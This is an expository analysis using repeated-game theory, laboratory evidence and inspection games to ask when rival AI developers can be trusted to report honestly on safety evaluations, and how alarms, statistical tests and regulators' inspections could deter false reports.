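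Even very patient developers may not end up honest. The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; final version 2018) describes the main reason, which economists call the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any possible combination of average payoffs, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone. Here a developer can secure 1 by always misreporting.

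Permanent honesty is one such equilibrium. In another, A is always honest while B lies in every fifth cycle, and each abandons honesty if the other departs from this pattern. A averages 2.4 and B averages 3.4. A tolerates the lies because it would get only 1 if honesty collapsed. However patient the developers are, permanent misreporting by both is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by being honest alone. With all these equilibria possible, the theory shows that developers could trust each other but not that they will reach that outcome.

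Laboratory experiments give some idea of when people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 participants made 157,170 choices in prisoner's dilemmas. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the pair would play another. The probability of continuing serves as δ. Each player saw exactly what the other had done, and after each repeated game they usually moved on to a new partner.

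The table shows how many participants cooperated in the first round of a repeated game, where cooperating is the equivalent of honest reporting. The last row covers games in which cooperating is the better choice even if the partner is equally likely to follow a trigger strategy or to always defect.

| | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
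| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation pays at even odds | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Once participants had some experience, they mostly stopped cooperating in games where, in theory, cooperation cannot last. But only about half cooperated in games where it can. Cooperation rates varied widely between games. In one treatment with a continuation probability of 0.875 and little to gain from defecting, 86% cooperated. Very few did in another treatment, where the loss from being cheated was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation.

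The condition δ ≥ 0.5 leaves out the loss from being cheated, which people who are unsure of their partner clearly consider. Suppose A thinks B either follows the trigger strategy or always lies. At δ = 0.9, if a lie comes out before the next cycle, being honest rather than always lying gains A 16 if B follows the trigger strategy and loses A 1 if B always lies. A expects to do better by being honest if it puts the chance that B follows the trigger strategy above 1/17, or about 6%. With a delay of three cycles, A needs to be 23% sure that B follows it. With a delay of six, A needs to be 79% sure, because an honest developer would suffer from B's lies for six cycles before finding out.

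So trust may fail well before the delay reaches its theoretical limit. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only in games very favorable to it, where players could gain by cooperating even if they were quite unsure of each other. A game with a six-cycle delay is much less favorable. This comparison is an extrapolation, because their experiments had no delays.

People also seem to use the strategies in the theory. Permanent defection, grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for most play in 15 of the 17 treatments for which researchers had identified strategies. Many participants therefore punished defection. Tit for tat begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last choice, so it forgives a partner that returns to cooperating.

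Most people in such experiments are students, who play for small sums. Their choices can show whether people respond to the chance of future dealings when the rules are clear, but not how patient a company is or how a board weighs a billion-dollar release against its reputation. A company may be more calculating than a student, but it also has lawyers, investors and employees who may disagree about whether to lie. Unlike participants in the laboratory, AI developers don't know the payoffs or see every defection immediately.

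Experience is another important difference. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by only about 14 percentage points in participants' first repeated game, but by 61 points in their fifteenth. Participants also learned from their partners, and those whose last partner had cooperated in the first round were 12 points more likely to do so in their next game. AI developers have no series of practice races with new rivals, so the results from first games may better predict their behavior. But developers have experience of other industries, and their executives can study the theory.

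### More rivals and larger prizes

An additional developer can raise the gain from lying, because a liar can take customers from every honest rival. Suppose a liar gains 2 from each rival. With four rivals it gains 8, but still loses only 2 per cycle if trust collapses. Honesty then requires δ^k to be at least 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. At δ = 0.9, the longest delay at which honesty can be sustained falls from six cycles to two.

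Every developer must also be patient enough. If each has an independent 90% chance of being patient enough, the chance that all are is 81% with two developers and 59% with five. Punishment also becomes harder to organize as the number of developers grows. If one of ten developers lies and the other nine abandon honest reporting in response, nine innocent developers suffer. To punish only the liar, the nine must agree on who lied and how to respond. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) likewise emphasizes that cooperation in large groups depends on what members know and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

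If all payoffs grew by 5% every cycle, honesty would be easier to sustain because future trust would be more valuable. Honesty is harder to sustain when one release is worth far more than those that follow it. Suppose one release multiplies that cycle's payoffs by m, after which they return to normal. A gains 2m by lying about that release. At δ = 0.9, the loss of trust lowers A's discounted future payoffs by 18 if the lie comes out before the next cycle, so A lies if m is greater than 9. With a delay of three cycles, the threshold falls to about 5.6, and with six it falls to 1.6.

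Trust may end before such a release if both developers expect the release to end it. Suppose they know that cycle 10 will be the last. Neither will have any future trust to protect then, so both will misreport. In cycle 9, they know that they will misreport in cycle 10 whatever happens, so honesty earns no reward and they misreport in cycle 9 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier cycle. A release that ends the race on a known date therefore undermines honesty from the start, while one that might come at any time weakens the incentive to be honest only through h.

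This argument holds only if both developers are certain which cycle is the last, and each is certain that the other is too. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from this shared certainty can make cooperation possible. In experiments, people also depart from the argument by often cooperating early in games with a fixed end, though Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a collapse near the end as typical. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found significantly less opportunism when the end was random, and the level of opportunism closely followed the theory.

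### A reputation for returning honesty

Uncertainty about whether a rival is strategic can also stop trust from unraveling. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that B thinks there is a small chance that A always plays tit for tat. A is actually strategic and lies whenever lying benefits it. But if A lies first, B learns that A is not a tit-for-tat player and stops trusting it, so A does better by imitating one while many cycles remain. B also has a reason to be honest, because A would retaliate if B lied.

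Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, however long the game lasts. In the equilibria that are best for the players, defection happens only near the end. If B sees a 10% chance of facing a tit-for-tat player, their formula, applied to the payoffs used here, guarantees honesty until 63 cycles remain. At 1%, it guarantees honesty until 603 remain. Few people expect the AI race to last that long, so the guarantee may never apply. But Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so honesty may last much longer than the formula implies.

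Their argument depends on the possibility that a developer will answer honesty with honesty and lies with lies. A developer that told the truth whatever its rivals did would be excellent for readers, but a rival could lie to it without fear of retaliation. In another version, the doubt is about whether a player prefers mutual cooperation to cheating. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both defect throughout. If both players' preferences are in doubt, cooperation can last until near the end, but defecting throughout is still an equilibrium.

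In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the tit-for-tat model in the laboratory and found that it appeared to predict behavior well. This is encouraging for trust between rivals, but the theory also implies that some players who look trustworthy will stop cooperating when the game is close to ending.

### Spending a good record on one large lie

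A strategic developer may build a reputation for honesty in order to exploit it later. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that credibility. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, point out that an enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend for a while. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), advisers in such models usually build trust early and then exploit it, which destroys the trust.

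Suppose a developer with a clean record is about to release its most valuable model. Suppose also that half of all developers would never lie to the public and half would lie whenever it benefited them. A believed lie gains 2 on an ordinary model and 30 on the most valuable one. Everyone discovers the lie in the next cycle and never believes the developer again. Five cycles before the most valuable release, a strategic developer can gain 2 by lying now or wait for 30, which is worth about 17.7 now with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 per cycle. So it waits and reports honestly for five cycles, even when the results are bad.

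Both kinds of developer have then made five honest reports, so readers cannot use the clean record to tell which kind they face. The chance that the developer is honest by nature is still 50%. If 30% of models are above the danger threshold, as in the earlier example, a model reported as "below" still has an 18% chance of being above it.

A clean record becomes informative only if some strategic developers are exposed because they tell smaller lies early instead of waiting. Suppose that out of 100 developers, 50 are honest by nature and 50 are strategic, and 20 of the strategic ones need money and lie early. Of the 80 with clean records, 50 are honest by nature, or about 63%. The chance that a model reported as "below" is above the threshold falls to 14%.

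How much a developer's past honesty proves therefore depends on what it could have gained by lying. Ten accurate reports about harmless models prove little, since the developer had nothing to hide. OpenAI's declaration that Astra was Critical is better evidence, to the extent that it hurt the company, but it would be weaker evidence that the company would report honestly on a later model worth ten times as much.

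A similar problem arises when a developer makes a promise, such as a pledge to delay a dangerous release. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a patient player who announces what it intends to do. A reputation for honesty can secure a high payoff if others are unsure which actions are available to the player, but may not if they know. Outsiders seldom know whether a developer is able to delay a release, so a reputation for keeping such pledges may be worth having.

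A developer can reduce its temptation to lie by dividing a large release into stages. At δ = 0.9, a developer that lies about a release worth 12 ordinary ones gains 24 but later loses 18, so it lies. Suppose instead that it widens access in four stages, one per cycle, each worth three ordinary releases, and that a lie in the first stage comes out before the second. Lying in the first stage then gains the developer only 6 and later loses it about 28, because the remaining stages also depend on trust. If the lie would come out only after the fourth stage, dividing the release would not help.

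## When a false report looks like an honest error

The threat of losing trust deters a lie only if someone notices it, and the analysis so far has assumed that someone always does. But a tester who gets a higher score than the developer published often cannot tell whether the developer lied or made an honest error. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring. Each player sees only a noisy signal of what the others did, so rivals have to respond to evidence that may be wrong.

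### Punishing the innocent

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm can secretly produce more than its share. The others see only the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak. In the equilibrium, firms hold back until the price drops below a set level. Then they all produce freely for a fixed period, in effect a price war, before returning to the agreement.

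The threat of a price war makes cheating unprofitable, so no firm cheats. Price wars start only after demand falls, and every firm knows at the start that the others haven't cheated. They have to fight anyway, because if they excused low prices, any firm could cheat and blame weak demand.

For AI developers, the equivalent of a low price is an alarm, meaning any public sign that a report was wrong, such as a leak, a higher score from another tester or an accident. In each cycle, an alarm occurs with probability p if one developer misreports and f if both are honest. This comparison makes false safety reports look easier to detect than they are, because cartel members see a price in every period that changes whenever anyone cheats, while no single public number changes in response to a false safety report.

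### How good the alarm has to be

Suppose that developers A and B report honestly until the first alarm and misreport forever after it. While trust lasts, each gets L more per cycle than it would after a collapse. Trust survives an honest cycle with probability 1 − f, so the value of trust over collapse, W, satisfies

W = L + δ(1 − f)W, which gives W = L/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

A lie gains g immediately and raises the chance of an alarm from f to p, which costs δ(p − f)W. Honesty is at least as good as lying if that cost is at least g. Rearranged, the condition is

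δ[(p − f)L/g + 1 − f] ≥ 1.

In the two-developer example, g and L are both 2. At δ = 0.9 and with no false alarms, the chance of exposure, p, must be at least 0.11, or about one in nine. This small chance is enough because the liar risks losing trust worth 20.

If f = 0.05, p must be at least 0.21. False alarms raise the minimum p because an honest developer may be blamed too, and because trust that will probably collapse anyway is less worth protecting. Even when everyone is honest, false alarms cause trust to break down after 20 cycles on average and reduce the value of cooperating from 3 to about 2.4 per cycle.

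| False-alarm rate (f) | Lowest p that sustains honesty at δ = 0.9 | Lowest p at δ = 0.99 | Average cycles until trust breaks down | Value per cycle at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 | Never | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 100 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 5 | 1.7 |

Patience helps less than it did when lies were always discovered. However close δ is to 1, p must be more than twice f in this example, because a patient developer also gives more weight to the false alarm that will eventually end trust. Reducing the gain from lying helps more. If a lie gained 1 instead of 2, the required p at δ = 0.9 and f = 0.05 would fall from 0.21 to 0.13.

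### When a lie leaves no trace

If p equals f, the first term in the brackets disappears and the condition becomes δ(1 − f) ≥ 1. No δ below 1 can satisfy it, so the developers cannot sustain honest reporting, however patient they are.

This result does not depend on the rule that the first alarm ends trust. Rivals and readers can respond only to what they see. If they see the same things with the same probabilities whether or not A lied, A can expect the same future either way, so lying gains it g. A longer punishment or a more suspicious rival does not remove this gain, since an honest A would suffer from it just as often.

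Future dealings therefore give a developer no reason to be honest in reports that leave no trace. Such a report is no more credible than a single message that nobody can verify. Readers can still believe it if they think the developer would not lie even for profit, or if something outside the relationship makes lying unprofitable. Otherwise, someone has to raise p above f through inspections or outside testing.

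The result at p = f applies only to lies that never become easier to detect than honest errors, so it does not cover lies that are discovered late.

### Why AI evaluations push p towards f

Nobody has measured p or f for developers' safety reports, but several features of the tests probably make the two values similar. For example, results vary with elicitation, so a later tester with better tools may get a higher score even if the developer was honest and careful.

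Suppose an outsider retests A's model after release, and only A's reports are in doubt. If A was honest, the retest score minus A's published score follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If A took 10 points off its score, the curve moves up by 10. The outsider raises an alarm if the retest exceeds the published score by more than some margin. The last column gives the p needed for honesty at δ = 0.9.

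| Margin that triggers an alarm | False-alarm rate (f) | Chance of exposing a 10-point lie | Chance of exposing a 5-point lie | Chance required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 31% | 69% | 50% | 73% |
| 10 points | 16% | 50% | 31% | 43% |
| 15 points | 7% | 31% | 16% | 24% |
| 25 points | 1% | 7% | 2% | 12% |

Margins of 10 and 15 points deter the larger lie. A margin of 5 produces too many false alarms, and a margin of 25 misses too many lies. No margin, including those not shown, deters the 5-point lie. A developer whose model is 4 points over a threshold needs only that smaller lie, and gains as much from it as a developer further over gains from the larger one. So the alarm is weakest for models near the threshold, where honest testers are also most likely to disagree.

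The harms that a false report hides are also rare. Suppose only a disaster could expose the lie, and hiding the danger raises the chance of one from 0.1% to 0.5% per cycle. At δ = 0.9, that increase would deter the lie only if the developer lost at least 28 times the lie's gain in each cycle of lost trust. A developer could mislead readers for decades without a disaster, and a disaster could also happen after an honest report.

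Safeguards can also hide the evidence that a report was false. If a model refuses to discuss how to grow a virus, customers see the same refusal whether the developer reported the hidden ability truthfully or understated it. A developer that reports "below" and drops its safeguards is more likely to be caught, since any user might then find the ability. Lying is therefore safest for the developer when the model has strong refusals or is not released at all. Such a lie may also do less immediate harm, but it still misleads regulators and rivals about what the model can do.

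### Evidence that points to one developer

In Green and Porter's cartel, everyone suffers in a price war because a low price does not show who cheated. Evidence that identifies the cheat allows much better outcomes. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extended the folk theorem to games in which players see only noisy public evidence. The result still requires patient players. Its central condition is that for any two players, there are circumstances in which no departure by one produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a departure by the other.

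An alarm that only sounds or stays silent cannot meet this condition if A's lies and B's lies trigger it equally often. According to a blogger's notes on the paper, *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), games typically meet it if there are at least as many public outcomes as the two players' choices combined. Two developers with two choices each would need four outcomes, such as no alarm, an alarm about A, an alarm about B, and alarms about both. The blogger adds that equilibria like Green and Porter's waste value only because they treat all players alike, and that even slightly unequal treatment restores the folk theorem.

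The gain comes from replacing a loss for everyone with a transfer between developers. Suppose an alarm about A obliges A to give something up to B in the next cycle, perhaps by delaying a release while B takes the customers. If p = 0.3 and f = 0.05 for each developer, a transfer worth 8.9 makes lying unprofitable at δ = 0.9, because the added expected loss from lying, 0.9 × 0.25 × 8.9, is about 2, enough to offset the gain. An honest developer sometimes has to make the transfer after a false alarm, but it receives as often as it gives, so both still average 3 per cycle. A would also rather make the transfer than refuse, because it would keep about 21 in total, while refusing and lying would bring 14 if trust then collapsed.

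AI reports already meet part of this requirement, because a surprising result about A's model can usually be traced to A. It is harder to tell A's lie from A's honest error. *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), another post on the same blog, describes a separate condition on the different actions open to a single player. When p = f, A's two actions look identical, so no transfer is large enough. If p were 0.06 and f were 0.05, the transfer would have to be about 222, more than seven times A's total expected earnings from permanent honesty.

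### When each developer sees different evidence

A public alarm lets both developers change strategy together. But rivals often have private evidence, which economists call private monitoring. A customer might tell B that A's supposedly harmless model wrote a working attack, and A might never learn of the conversation.

A private tip creates a problem even if B is willing to punish a liar. In an equilibrium where developers are honest, B has to conclude that the tip was a false alarm. B would still stop being honest after a public alarm, because it would expect A to do the same, but after a private tip it expects A to carry on as before. B can keep up to 30 in future payoffs by staying honest and would get only 14 by starting to misreport, so it ignores the tip. But if A knows that B ignores private tips, it can lie without worrying that a tip will lead B to punish it.

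Developers might solve this by announcing what they have seen, which turns scattered evidence into a shared record that everyone can act on at once. Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima analyzed such communication in 1998. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) cites Compte's work as one of several approaches to private monitoring.

An accusation is also a report that nobody can check. If A had to compensate B whenever B reported a bad sign, B would invent bad signs. In theory, the solution is to keep a developer's reports from affecting its own payoff, so that it gains nothing by lying. With only two developers, any penalty A pays is then lost to both, because it cannot go to B. If there is a third developer, C, it can receive the penalty A pays because of B's report, provided B and C have no side deal.

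Players can also collect evidence for several periods before announcing it, which makes each judgment more reliable. This works better for firms that meet every week than for developers that report a few times a year.

Cooperation can survive small differences in the evidence each side sees. Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, proved that a version of the folk theorem holds when monitoring is private but almost public. Two developers that read the same incident reports and test each other's released models might come close to this condition. Monitoring of unreleased models falls far short of it, because the evidence is mostly inside one company.

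### Why a good reputation fades

With perfect monitoring, a developer can keep a reputation for honesty forever, because its first lie would destroy it. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows that a reputation may not last when others see a long-lived player's behavior only through a noisy public signal. In the model, the player either always keeps to a commitment or acts in its own interest. If the committed behavior is not what a self-interested player would choose in a one-off game, others will almost certainly recognize a self-interested player in the end.

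A reputation fades because, once it is strong, one bad sign does little damage to it. Suppose an alarm follows 5% of honest reports and 25% of lies, and readers think a dishonest developer would lie every time. If readers start out 50% sure that a developer is honest, one alarm lowers their confidence to 17%, but if they start out 99% sure, it falls only to 95%. A trusted developer therefore risks little by lying once, and it has the same reason to lie again next time.

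Over 40 reports, a developer that always lied would set off about 10 alarms on average, compared with 2 for an honest developer. Ten alarms would lower readers' confidence that the developer is honest from 99% to about 1%. At four reports a year, the pace assumed from here on, 40 reports would take ten years. By the theorem, readers will eventually learn the truth, but that helps little if the most dangerous models arrive sooner.

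Reputation still has value in the meantime. In an example that Cripps and colleagues give, a player gets 2 per period for being honest and trusted, 3 for cheating while trusted, and 1 for cheating while distrusted. If readers know that the player is self-interested and it is patient enough, the most it can average is

2 − f/(p − f),

provided that p is more than twice f. With f = 0.05 and p = 0.25, this is 1.75. If readers think the player may be honest by nature, a very patient player can average close to 2, or more than the game allows without that doubt. But the effect is temporary.

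Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson's 2004 follow-up, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, deals with private reputations. Rivals' opinions of each other are often private, since B need not tell A how much it trusts A's reports.

These results require that readers be able to identify the player's behavior given enough signals. When p = f, no number of signals would be enough, so a dishonest developer's reputation would not fade, but readers would not have learned anything from that reputation either.

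Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something renews others' doubt about what kind of player they face. A change of leadership at an AI company could do this. Readers would be less sure of the new managers, so a single alarm would again hurt the company. The old record would also become weaker evidence, which is a loss for a company that had earned a good one.

### Shorter punishments

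Ending trust forever is wasteful if honest developers will sometimes be punished. In Green and Porter's model, firms return to their agreement after a fixed period, and developers could do the same. The table gives the shortest period of mutual misreporting that deters a lie at δ = 0.9 and f = 0.05.

| Chance that a lie raises an alarm (p) | Shortest punishment that works | Value per cycle to honest developers |
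|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 cycles | 2.8 |
| 0.50 | 4 cycles | 2.7 |
| 0.30 | 8 cycles | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 13 cycles | 2.5 |
| 0.22 | 25 cycles | 2.4 |

At p = 0.5, a year without trust is enough to deter a false report. At p = 0.22, it takes more than six years, and the race may be over by then. Below about 0.21, even permanent punishment fails to deter. Shortening the punishment preserves part of the value of cooperation when the evidence is good, but it does not make up for poor evidence.

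Developers report often enough for this remedy to work if p is high. The remedy still harms readers, because after every false alarm two previously honest developers mislead the public for a time.

### Forgiving the first bad sign

Experiments suggest that people respond to noise by becoming more tolerant. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas at Harvard. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. In most treatments, each move also had a known chance of being switched to its opposite. Participants learned when their own move had been switched, but they saw only their partner's final move, so they had to guess whether an apparent betrayal was an accident.

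The table compares three error rates in the version where cooperation brought the largest benefit relative to its cost. "Tolerated" means a player cooperated right after the partner's first defection. "Forgave" means a player who had stopped cooperating in response to a defection started cooperating again.

| Chance that a move is reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | Tolerated the first defection | Forgave after punishing |
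|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A low error rate did not reduce cooperation, apparently because participants gave each other the benefit of the doubt. Many said afterwards that they had assumed a partner's first defection was an error. At the higher error rate, cooperation fell significantly, though most participants still did not retaliate against a single defection.

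Cooperation also depended on how much players could gain. With an error rate of 1/8, the cooperation rate was 32% in the version without a cooperative equilibrium and between 49% and 61% in the three versions with one. In those three, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that a 2016 replication by Camerer and colleagues succeeded.

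The most common cooperative strategies included tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. A developer using it would wait for alarms in two consecutive cycles before retaliating. If f = 0.05, two honest cycles in a row would both raise alarms only 0.25% of the time. If p = 0.5, two lies in a row would do so 25% of the time. Two alarms in a row would therefore be much stronger evidence of lying than one.

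But a developer could lie in every other cycle. Each pair of cycles would then contain one lie and one honest report, and both reports in a pair would raise alarms only 2.5% of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues found the same weakness in tit for two tats, which was not an equilibrium in any of their treatments because a player could exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation.

Their games lasted about eight rounds on average, equivalent to two years of reports, so developers report often enough for this kind of tolerance to matter. A bigger difference between the experiment and safety reporting is the quality of the evidence. At the higher error rate, a player saw a defection 7/8 of the time when the partner had chosen to defect (p = 0.875) and 1/8 of the time when the partner had not (f = 0.125). The experiment shows that people can cooperate when bad news is fairly reliable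 but sometimes wrong, which gives no reason to expect cooperation when a lie and an honest error look almost the same.

### Testing a whole record of reports

Even if one report is weak evidence of a developer's honesty, a long series might be stronger evidence. Capitaine and colleagues use this idea to build a strategy in which players cooperate, run a statistical test on the growing record and punish permanently once the evidence is strong enough. They compare it to audits of company accounts and to the Athlete Biological Passport, which looks for doping in an athlete's measurements over time.

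The first version of the method keeps a running score for each player. The score starts at 1 and rises when the player's behavior fits a departure from the agreement better than it fits compliance. A compliant player's score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. This version assumes that players see every action but not the probabilities with which others chose it. A hidden lie is harder to detect because nobody else sees the action, but the same kind of score can use alarms instead.

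Suppose again that only A's reports are in doubt, with f = 0.05 and p = 0.25. Each alarm multiplies A's score by 5, and each quiet cycle lowers it by about a fifth. Alarms in the first two cycles would bring the score to 25 and trigger punishment, but two alarms separated by several quiet cycles would not.

The table shows the minimum number of cycles a test needs, on average, to catch a developer that lies every cycle, if the test has a 5% chance of ever punishing an honest developer.

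| Chance that a lie raises an alarm (p), with f = 0.05 | Cycles needed on average | Time at four reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 1 year |
| 0.25 | 13 | 3 years |
| 0.15 | 43 | 11 years |
| 0.10 | 145 | 36 years |
| 0.06 | About 3,000 | 750 years |
| 0.05 | Never | Never |

Capitaine and colleagues give a condition for how patient players must be, similar to the one for lies that come out after a delay. With the payoffs used here and δ = 0.9, the test must catch a liar within about six cycles, which requires a p of roughly 0.4 or higher. A p of 0.21 would be enough if trust ended at the first alarm, but a false alarm would then end trust between honest developers after 20 cycles on average. The statistical test needs the higher p, but it gives honest developers a 95% chance of never losing trust.

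The test is also much weaker against occasional lies. A developer that lied in one report out of ten would raise alarms 7% of the time, and the test would need about 800 cycles to catch it. Capitaine and colleagues prove their guarantee only against players who behave the same way throughout, so it does not cover a developer that is honest for years and then lies about its most valuable model. The clean record would even protect that developer, because every cycle without an alarm lowers the score.

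The second version handles changing behavior by dividing the game into batches and testing each one separately, so a good record in earlier batches cannot hide later lies. But it no longer limits false punishment over the whole game, and a player can cheat freely until the batch ends. Longer batches make the test more accurate but leave more time for cheating.

Suppose a test for two developers allows a gap of 20 percentage points between expected and observed behavior. The paper's formula then requires batches of 64 reports to guarantee at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in each batch. At four reports a year, one batch would take 16 years. The formula is conservative, and a real test could need fewer reports, but hardly few enough for companies that release a few major models a year.

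Adding developers makes the test slower. With five developers under suspicion, the risk of falsely accusing each one has to be limited to 1% to keep the overall risk at 5%. This stricter limit lengthens the times in the table by about half.

Developers could speed up the test by making more claims that others can check. If a report contained 20 claims, each with p = 0.15 and f = 0.05, a test might catch a consistent liar in about two cycles instead of 43. This works only if the errors are independent. In a system card, the same team often runs many tests with the same tools and time limits, so one honest weakness in elicitation could make 20 scores too low at once and look like 20 lies. Claims based on different methods would add more evidence than extra scores from the same set-up, as long as someone outside the company can check them.

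## Inspections and penalties by a regulator

If a lie and an honest error look almost the same from outside a company, telling them apart may require looking inside it. A regulator with legal powers could read a developer's logs, question its staff, repeat its tests and fine it for lying. But inspections cost money, so the regulator will not inspect every report, and developers know this. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the study of such problems to 1960s work on arms control, which later spread to auditing and environmental protection.

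### How the inspection game works

Suppose a developer's model is over a danger threshold, and the developer can either say so or misreport. The regulator decides whether to inspect without knowing which the developer has done. As before, a misreport that isn't caught gains the developer g = 2. If the regulator catches it, the developer is F = 8 worse off than if it had been honest. An inspection costs the regulator c = 1 and catches a misreport with probability a = 0.5. A misreport does harm worth B = 10 to the public unless the regulator catches it. The numbers are illustrative, and the developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

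| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer misreports** | −3, −6 | 2, −10 |
| **Developer reports honestly** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The −3 is the average of 2 and −8, because an inspection catches the lie half the time. The −6 is the cost of the inspection plus a 50% chance of the harm.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the regulator always inspected, the developer would be honest. Inspections would then find nothing, so the regulator would stop, the developer would start misreporting, and the regulator would have to resume inspecting. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

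If the regulator inspects with probability q, it discovers a misreport with probability q·a. Discovery takes away the gain g and costs the developer F, so misreporting is worth

g − q·a·(F + g)

on average. This is zero when

q = g/(a(F + g)) = 2/(0.5 × 10) = 0.4.

If the developer misreports with probability m, an inspection prevents harm of m·a·B on average and costs c. The regulator is indifferent when

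m = c/(aB) = 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2.

The regulator therefore inspects 40% of the time and the developer misreports 20% of the time. Since inspections catch only a fifth of the misreports, 16% of reports are false and stay undiscovered. With many developers, the 20% can be the share that misreport, so no company has to choose at random.

### Why a larger fine may not reduce lying

The formula for m contains neither F nor g, so a higher fine does not change how often developers lie. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, explains this result with drivers and police. When speeding fines rise, drivers slow down at first. The police then patrol less because they find fewer offenders, and speeding returns to its old level. Tsebelis thinks people miss this because they treat the chance of meeting a patrol like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on what drivers do.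 He applies the same reasoning to regulated industries.

| Change from the example | Inspection rate | Misreporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
| Loss if caught rises from 8 to 18 | 20% | 20% |
| Gain from lying rises from 2 to 4 | 67% | 20% |
| Inspection cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 40% | 10% |
| Accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 25% | 12.5% |

A higher fine saves the regulator money because fewer inspections can then deter the same amount of lying. Cheaper or more accurate inspections make reports more truthful because inspecting is then worthwhile even when lies are rare.

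Tsebelis points out that researchers had established that how often the police enforce the law has an effect, but had not established that the size of the penalty does. He treats this as indirect support for his theory, but the support is weak because researchers might also miss an effect that is hard to measure. One critic of the set-up, Bianco, argues in Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment*, that the game should be repeated instead of played once. His objection fits AI well, because a regulator would deal with the same few developers again and again and could build a reputation for inspecting.

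The example also assumes that when a report is false, the regulator knows the model is dangerous. In practice, the regulator sees many reports that models are below the threshold, most of them true, and an inspection is worth its cost only if at least 20% of these reports are false. If 30 of 100 models are above the threshold, their developers can misreport 58% of the time before the share of false reports reaches 20%. If only 10 are above it, their developers can all lie and the regulator still has no reason to inspect. A regulator that weighs costs and benefits one report at a time may therefore ignore a rare danger, unless the harm is very large. If an undiscovered misreport did harm of 100 instead of 10, inspections would be worthwhile once 2% of the reports were false.

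### Announcing the inspection rate in advance

The regulator does much better if it can commit to an inspection rate before the developer chooses whether to lie. If it announces that it will inspect slightly more than 40% of reports and the developer believes it, lying loses money on average, so the developer reports honestly. The regulator then pays only for inspections, about 0.4 per report. Without the commitment, it loses an average of 2 per report from inspections and undetected lies. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves a general version of this result for inspectors who prefer compliance to catching offenders. Commitment also makes a higher fine useful, because with F = 18 the regulator could deter every lie by inspecting just over 20% of reports.

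The regulator's promise is hard to keep because once developers are honest, each inspection costs 1 and finds nothing, so a regulator short of money will want to skip some. If developers expect this, they are no longer deterred. A law that fixes the number of inspections would help, as would a public lottery to select which reports to inspect. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel whose odds the inspected party can verify.

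The regulator also has to make its inspections last through the year. Suppose a developer files a report each quarter and the regulator can make only one inspection a year, which always exposes a lie in that quarter's report. In von Stengel's solution, applied to g = 2 and F = 8, the regulator inspects in the first quarter with probability 1/8. If it still has its inspection, it uses it in the second quarter with probability 1/7, in the third with probability 1/6, and otherwise in the fourth. The developer stays honest until it sees the inspection and then lies for the rest of the year. It gains 1.5 a year on average, compared with 8 without inspections. The regulator has to save its inspection for the last quarter most of the time, because using it early leaves the developer free to lie.

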